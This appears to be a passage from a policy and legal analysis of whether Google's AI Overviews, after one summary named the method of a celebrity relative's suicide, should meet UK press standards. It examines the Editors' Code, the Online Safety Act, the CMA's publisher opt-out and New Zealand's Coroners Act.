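Most of the known corrections to AI Overviews followed outside criticism. The liver test summaries disappeared after the Guardian wrote about them, and Google adjusted some of its answers after Common Sense Media shared its draft. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that harm from AI health answers leaves no record outside the company, and that users have no channel for reporting it. Agius knew how search works, had a professional audience on LinkedIn and got the attention of a trade paper. A bereaved relative or someone already struggling would have found it much harder to reach Google, and might not have wanted to try.

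Google doesn't have to wait for people like Agius. British newspapers report the deaths of only a few well-known people as suicides in a given week, so Google's staff could run the obvious searches, including searches for relatives, within an hour of the first stories and replace any summary that contains a method. This would miss private individuals and unusual wordings, but it would cover the deaths for which the evidence of imitation is strongest.

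## Should AI summaries of news be held to press standards?

Google could leave suicide methods out of its summaries without any new law. Mind doesn't want to depend on Google choosing to do so. Lois Sparkes argued that if AI Overviews cover news, regulators must hold them to the standards of traditional media. Her argument needs four premises:

1. AI Overviews report news.
2. News reports of suicide can do harm.
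3. The press has standards for reporting suicide because of that harm.
4. Anyone who does the same thing as the press should meet the same standards.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "the same standards" would be.

### Do AI Overviews report news?

In its December 2025 letter to a coroner, Google described Search as "an index of information on the open web" that returns links to relevant pages. Ten months earlier, Amanda Storey, who runs trust and safety for Google in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, had told MPs that an AI Overview takes information from several sites and "condenses that into an answer", according to the transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). An index doesn't condense pages into an answer, and someone who reads an Overview about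 a death learns who died and when, much as they would from a short news item.

The death of a television presenter's brother also fits Parliament's definition of news. The Online Safety Act 2023, the main UK law on harmful online material, counts information about current affairs as "news-related material", along with "gossip about celebrities, other public figures or other persons in the news".

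Google is not a "recognised news publisher" under the Act, which requires a company to have news as its main business, put someone in charge of what it publishes, follow a standards code and handle complaints. News isn't Google's main business, and nobody decides to publish a particular Overview. Google also has no reporter at the inquest and can't ring the police to check a fact. These differences make mistakes more likely, but a sentence about a suicide method is no less harmful in an Overview than in a newspaper.

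More people may rely on AI summaries instead of news stories. Publishers expect their traffic from search engines to fall by 43%, according to interface, a European think tank, though publishers have a stake in the issue.

### Why the press has standards

Research on celebrity suicides supports the premise that news reports can do harm. Mind doesn't need to prove that a particular summary harmed someone, because editors follow Clause 5 without proof that their own stories have harmed anyone.

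However, preventing harm is only one reason for the press rules. iMediaEthics' *UK Journalists have new guidance for reporting on suicides* describes IPSO guidance that also recognises that coverage can "draw attention to circumstances which may lead to further deaths" if nobody acts. A newspaper investigating a failing hospital may have to explain how a patient died. Google had no comparable reason to include the method in its answer to "Caroline Flack brother".

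The standards are also less strict than Mind's statement implies. Newspapers choose whether to join IPSO, and the Act accepts a standards code that a publisher wrote itself. But broadcasters need a licence, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces its conditions. "Traditional media" includes both, so Sparkes could be asking for anything from a self-written code to a statutory licence.

### What the same standards would achieve

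If Parliament applied the Editors' Code to AI Overviews, the Flack summary might well comply, because IPSO usually lets newspapers name a method and the Code has no rule on prominence or helplines. Most of Mind's complaint would remain unresolved. The charities' guidelines are stricter, but they are voluntary for newspapers too. Mind therefore has to ask for a stricter rule for Google than for the Daily Star, or a stricter rule for both.

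There is a decent case for being stricter with Google than with newspapers. If a newspaper leaves the method out of an inquest report, it omits part of a public hearing, and some readers may have no other account. Google's summary appears above links to the full reports, so its readers lose much less if it leaves the method out.

IPSO also expects journalists to be able to justify any detail of the method they include, as iMediaEthics reported. An editor can weigh whether a detail belongs in a particular story. Apparently nobody at Google did that for the Flack summary, so leaving the method out by default is safer.

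It is easier to defend the weaker premise that anyone who reports news should take the same care, under rules that suit how they work. Some of the press's duties would apply to Google almost unchanged. A recognised news publisher must have a UK address, a complaints procedure and someone with legal responsibility for what it publishes. Google could provide all three for AI Overviews without having an editor read each summary.

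### Google's possible replies

Condensing a news story means choosing what to keep and where to put it, and in this case Google's software put the method near the beginning. That weakens any defence that Google only condenses what publishers have already printed. The Online Safety Act makes a similar distinction between reproducing and editing. It exempts a news article reproduced in full from its rules on search, but not an extract. It exempts an edited video or audio clip only if the publisher made the edit.

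Google should not be excused because the Daily Star put the method in a subheading. If one publisher's lapse excused the next, no newspaper would have to follow a rule once a competitor had broken it. The press rules are voluntary, and Google could make a similar commitment by announcing that its summaries will follow Samaritans' guidelines.

Scale is a more serious difficulty. Storey told the MPs that Google removed 5.5 billion advertisements in 2023 and couldn't do such work with people alone. On some products, software detects 95% of the removed material before any user reports it. About 16,000 people use a 170-page manual to rate the quality of search results, but they can't read every Overview before it appears.

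Google can write one rule for a whole class of searches. After Overviews repeated racist claims about average IQ in several countries, Storey said, Google stopped showing Overviews for searches where the web had too little reliable material. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, complained that the original answers had stayed up for more than a few days, and Storey accepted that Google had been slow. Google could apply a similar rule to searches about recent deaths.

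The last objection is that broad rules would suppress true and useful information. This objection is stronger against a law than against a policy Google adopts itself. Under the human rights test in Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), a limit on free expression must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. A ban on AI summaries that mention suicide would probably fail the necessity requirement, because it would also remove summaries about prevention, bereavement and deaths in custody.

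A narrower rule would be easier to justify. When someone searches for a person who has recently died, Google could leave the method of death out of its summary and keep the links to the newspapers. This is harder when the method is newsworthy, such as when a death reveals a dangerous product. Software will sometimes misjudge these cases, but the reader can still open the article.

### What the Online Safety Act requires of Google

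Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act*, written for the House of Commons Library, that the Act covers search services such as Google and Bing. Its duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025, and Woodhouse expects the whole Act to be in operation by mid-2027. Google accepts that it has duties under the Act and mentions risk assessment and search moderation in its letter to the coroner.

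Under the Act's chapter on search services, Google must assess how likely people are to come across illegal content in its results, and run systems designed to minimise that risk. If children are likely to use the service, Google must also protect them from some lawful content. The most serious category includes content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for suicide". The chapter has no similar duty to protect adults from lawful content.

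Prominence matters more under the Act than under the Editors' Code. When a search company assesses risk, it must consider how it "indexes, organises and presents search results", and its safety measures may have to cover the order of those results. But these duties concern only content that is illegal or harmful to children, so they don't give Ofcom a general power to decide what appears at the top of the page.

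It is less certain that the text of an AI Overview counts as "search content", the material that the duties cover. The Act defines search results as content that a search engine presents in response to a request, which seems to include Overviews. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) supports this reading. In it, Ofcom counted AI tools as search services if they change, add to or help deliver an existing search engine's results, though it didn't mention AI Overviews by name.

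On 4 November 2025 the minister Baroness Merron told the House of Lords that the Act's search rules apply to AI services that search the live internet, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). Ofcom's discussion paper *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), published the same day, uses Google's AI Overviews as an example of an AI summary but declines to say whether any specific provider of such a tool is a regulated search service. Google Search plainly is one, so the doubt is about the text that Google's model writes.

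The Act's definition of search content excludes anything on a recognised news publisher's website, links to its articles and full copies of them. If Metro and the Daily Star are recognised publishers, Google has no duty under these rules to make their stories safe. Google's own paraphrase is neither on a newspaper's website nor a full copy, so the exemption probably doesn't cover it. The same sentence could therefore be exempt in the Daily Star and regulated in an AI Overview. Google might argue that a phrase copied word for word still belongs to the newspaper, and the definition doesn't clearly settle that.

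### Whether a factual account of a death is covered

Even if an Overview is search content, the duties apply only if what it contains is illegal or harmful to children.

Under the Suicide Act 1961, it is a crime to intentionally encourage or assist suicide. An ordinary news report doesn't show that intention, and *Dedicated discussion forums and the Online Safety Act*, an analysis of how the law applies to suicide forums, notes that Ofcom's draft guidance recognised some reporting on suicide as lawful. Google couldn't defend an Overview just by saying that software wrote it, because machine-written content can amount to an offence under the Online Safety Act. But nothing in Agius's description suggests that the Flack summary encouraged anyone to take their own life.

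The rules for children are broader. A factual sentence that names a method doesn't encourage or promote suicide in the ordinary sense of those words, but it might provide instructions if it included enough practical detail, whatever the writer's purpose. IPSO makes a similar distinction between the name of a method and information that would help someone copy it. Ofcom also tells companies in its guidance to consider context, including how a service presents the content, but a factual news summary has little context that would make it promotional.

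The Act also has a catch-all category for content that presents "a material risk of significant harm" to an appreciable number of children. The research on celebrity suicides might support including details of the method in that category, at least when the dead person was famous. But Google's duty would cover only the kinds of content that its own risk assessment had identified. The duty to minimise children's exposure also applies only when the danger comes from the nature of the content, not from "the fact of its dissemination", and the complaint about prominence is largely about dissemination.

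On this reading, the Flack summary probably didn't breach the Act unless the text behind the "show more" button amounted to instructions. A court or Ofcom could read the categories more broadly.

Someone who objected to the summary would also have trouble getting a decision. Google must by law let people report content they consider illegal or harmful to children. They can then complain to Ofcom, but Woodhouse explains that Ofcom can't resolve individual complaints and uses them only to judge how a service is performing. The voluntary press system offers complainants more, because IPSO will examine a complaint about a single subheading and publish a ruling.

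### New powers over AI in 2026

Parliament has since given ministers more power over AI services through the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The government wanted to close a gap that Ofcom had described in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). The Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't produce pornography.

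The new law lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from "illegal AI-generated content" and from the use of AI to commit certain serious offences, in wording quoted by the law firm Wiggin. Baroness Kidron, a peer who campaigns on children's safety online, objected that the power covered only illegal content, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). She was concerned about children and chatbots, but the same limit would leave out most news summaries, including those about deaths, because they are lawful whether a person or a language model writes them.

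The power has no effect until ministers make regulations. In *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Stephenson Harwood expected the government to make them, and linked the plans to a consultation on children's safety that closed in May. Woodhouse's October overview still described the Act as covering user-to-user services, such as social media, and search services, with no separate category for AI.

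In *AI Chatbots* (February 2026), the charity Samaritans had gone further, calling for the law to cover every chatbot, whether or not it works as a search engine, and for dedicated guidance from Ofcom. Its main concern was people who confide in chatbots during a crisis. Ofcom could, without a new law, use the same guidance to say whether an AI Overview is search content and when method detail in a news summary becomes instructions.

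### Competition rules and the right to opt out

On 3 June 2026, four weeks before the Flack searches, another regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google to let publishers withhold their material from its AI features. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, and publishers must be able to opt out for a single page or a whole section of a website. Google may not punish publishers that opt out by ranking their ordinary links lower.

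Such a control could let a newspaper publish a full inquest report and keep its ordinary link in Google's results while preventing the AI Overview from using the page. But it came too late for the Flack case. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google needed the full nine-month implementation period, until about March 2027, to introduce the page-level control. Google expected to launch some other controls in June 2026.

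Like the settings that block extracts, the opt-out is limited as a safety measure because Google can still take the method from another publisher. Opting out might even make the summaries worse. If only careful newspapers withhold their inquest reports, Google's model will have to rely more on careless websites.

The CMA wanted publishers to get a fair deal and to be able to trust how Google uses and credits their work; it wasn't trying to prevent suicides. Its order does bear on the puzzling citation of The Times, because Google must take reasonable steps to attribute material clearly and accurately. A newspaper credited with a detail that isn't in its story can now point to that rule. Some respondents had asked for a special complaints procedure for attribution, but the CMA wasn't convinced that one was necessary. Correcting the citation also wouldn't remove the method from the summary.

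### New Zealand's restriction

New Zealand law restricts what anyone may publish about a suicide. The Mental Health Foundation's *Safely reporting about suicide* (2025) explains section 71 of the Coroners Act 2006, which Parliament clarified in 2016. Without an exemption from the chief coroner, nobody may make public the method or suspected method of a suicide, or any detail that might suggest it, such as the place. Nobody may call a death a suicide until a coroner has found that it was one, though "suspected suicide" is allowed.

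According to the guide, these restrictions also apply to public statements, social media posts, correspondence, and foreign stories that New Zealand media republish.

Those rules would have restricted most of the Flack summary. They would have forbidden any mention of the method, wherever it appeared on the page. They would also have forbidden the bodily effect, the location and the account of how he was found, if those details suggested the method. The summary would have had to describe the death as a "suspected" suicide.

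Google's liability is less clear. If a private person's social media post makes something public, an answer that Google shows to anyone who types three words should count too. Google might reply that its software writes each answer for one searcher, but the restriction covers correspondence, which can also have a single reader. A New Zealand court would still have to decide whether a company "makes public" a sentence that none of its staff wrote or read, and whether the law applies to an American company answering searches from abroad. The 2016 amendment came eight years before AI Overviews, so its drafters can hardly have had them in mind.

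Copying the whole restriction would have serious drawbacks for Britain. Newspapers could no longer report some of what is said at public inquests, and bereaved parents might need official permission to describe how their child died, even to warn others. Parliament could instead restrict only automated summaries, leaving relatives and reporters free to speak. Mind's concern about timing would support a ban that lasts until the inquest ends, but the risk of imitation continues after that, so a permanent default ban with exceptions makes more sense.

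### Blame, prevention and accountability

People who argue about the Flack summary can easily confuse three questions: who is to blame, who could have prevented the harm with the least effort, and who can be held accountable for it.

Google and the newspapers share the blame, because either could have left the method out. The Daily Star chose to put it in a subheading, and a person there presumably approved it. Google's staff probably never saw the sentence in the Overview, but they built the system that produced it. The company had already said that it tried to keep Overviews off highly sensitive subjects, so it could foresee this kind of mistake, even if not this particular one.

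Google could have protected searchers more easily than newspapers could. It needed only one rule to keep the method out of its summary, whereas every newspaper would have had to omit it, as would any foreign website that Google might retrieve. Newspapers were better placed to protect people who went straight to their stories, which no change to an Overview would affect. The reply that newspapers printed the method first is therefore relevant to blame, but it's a poor reason for Google not to adopt the rule.

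Mind's complaint is strongest on accountability. IPSO can rule on the Daily Star's story, even if it would probably allow the subheading. Ofcom can fine Google under the Online Safety Act, but probably not for a factual sentence about a death, and the CMA's order concerns publishers' rights. Google's American base can also be an obstacle. In the case that led to the December 2025 letter, Google told Ofcom that US law would prevent it from handing over a dead user's stored data, even if Ofcom issued a formal notice. That law concerns private data and wouldn't stop Ofcom from regulating what Google displays in Britain.

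Parliament could close much of this gap without applying the Editors' Code to Google. It could require large search companies to publish a policy on summaries of reported suicides, accept complaints from anyone, including bereaved relatives, and publish their decisions on those complaints. Ofcom would check whether each company followed its own policy. Google could then write its own standards code, as the Online Safety Act already allows news publishers to do, but the public could read the code and complain when Google broke it.
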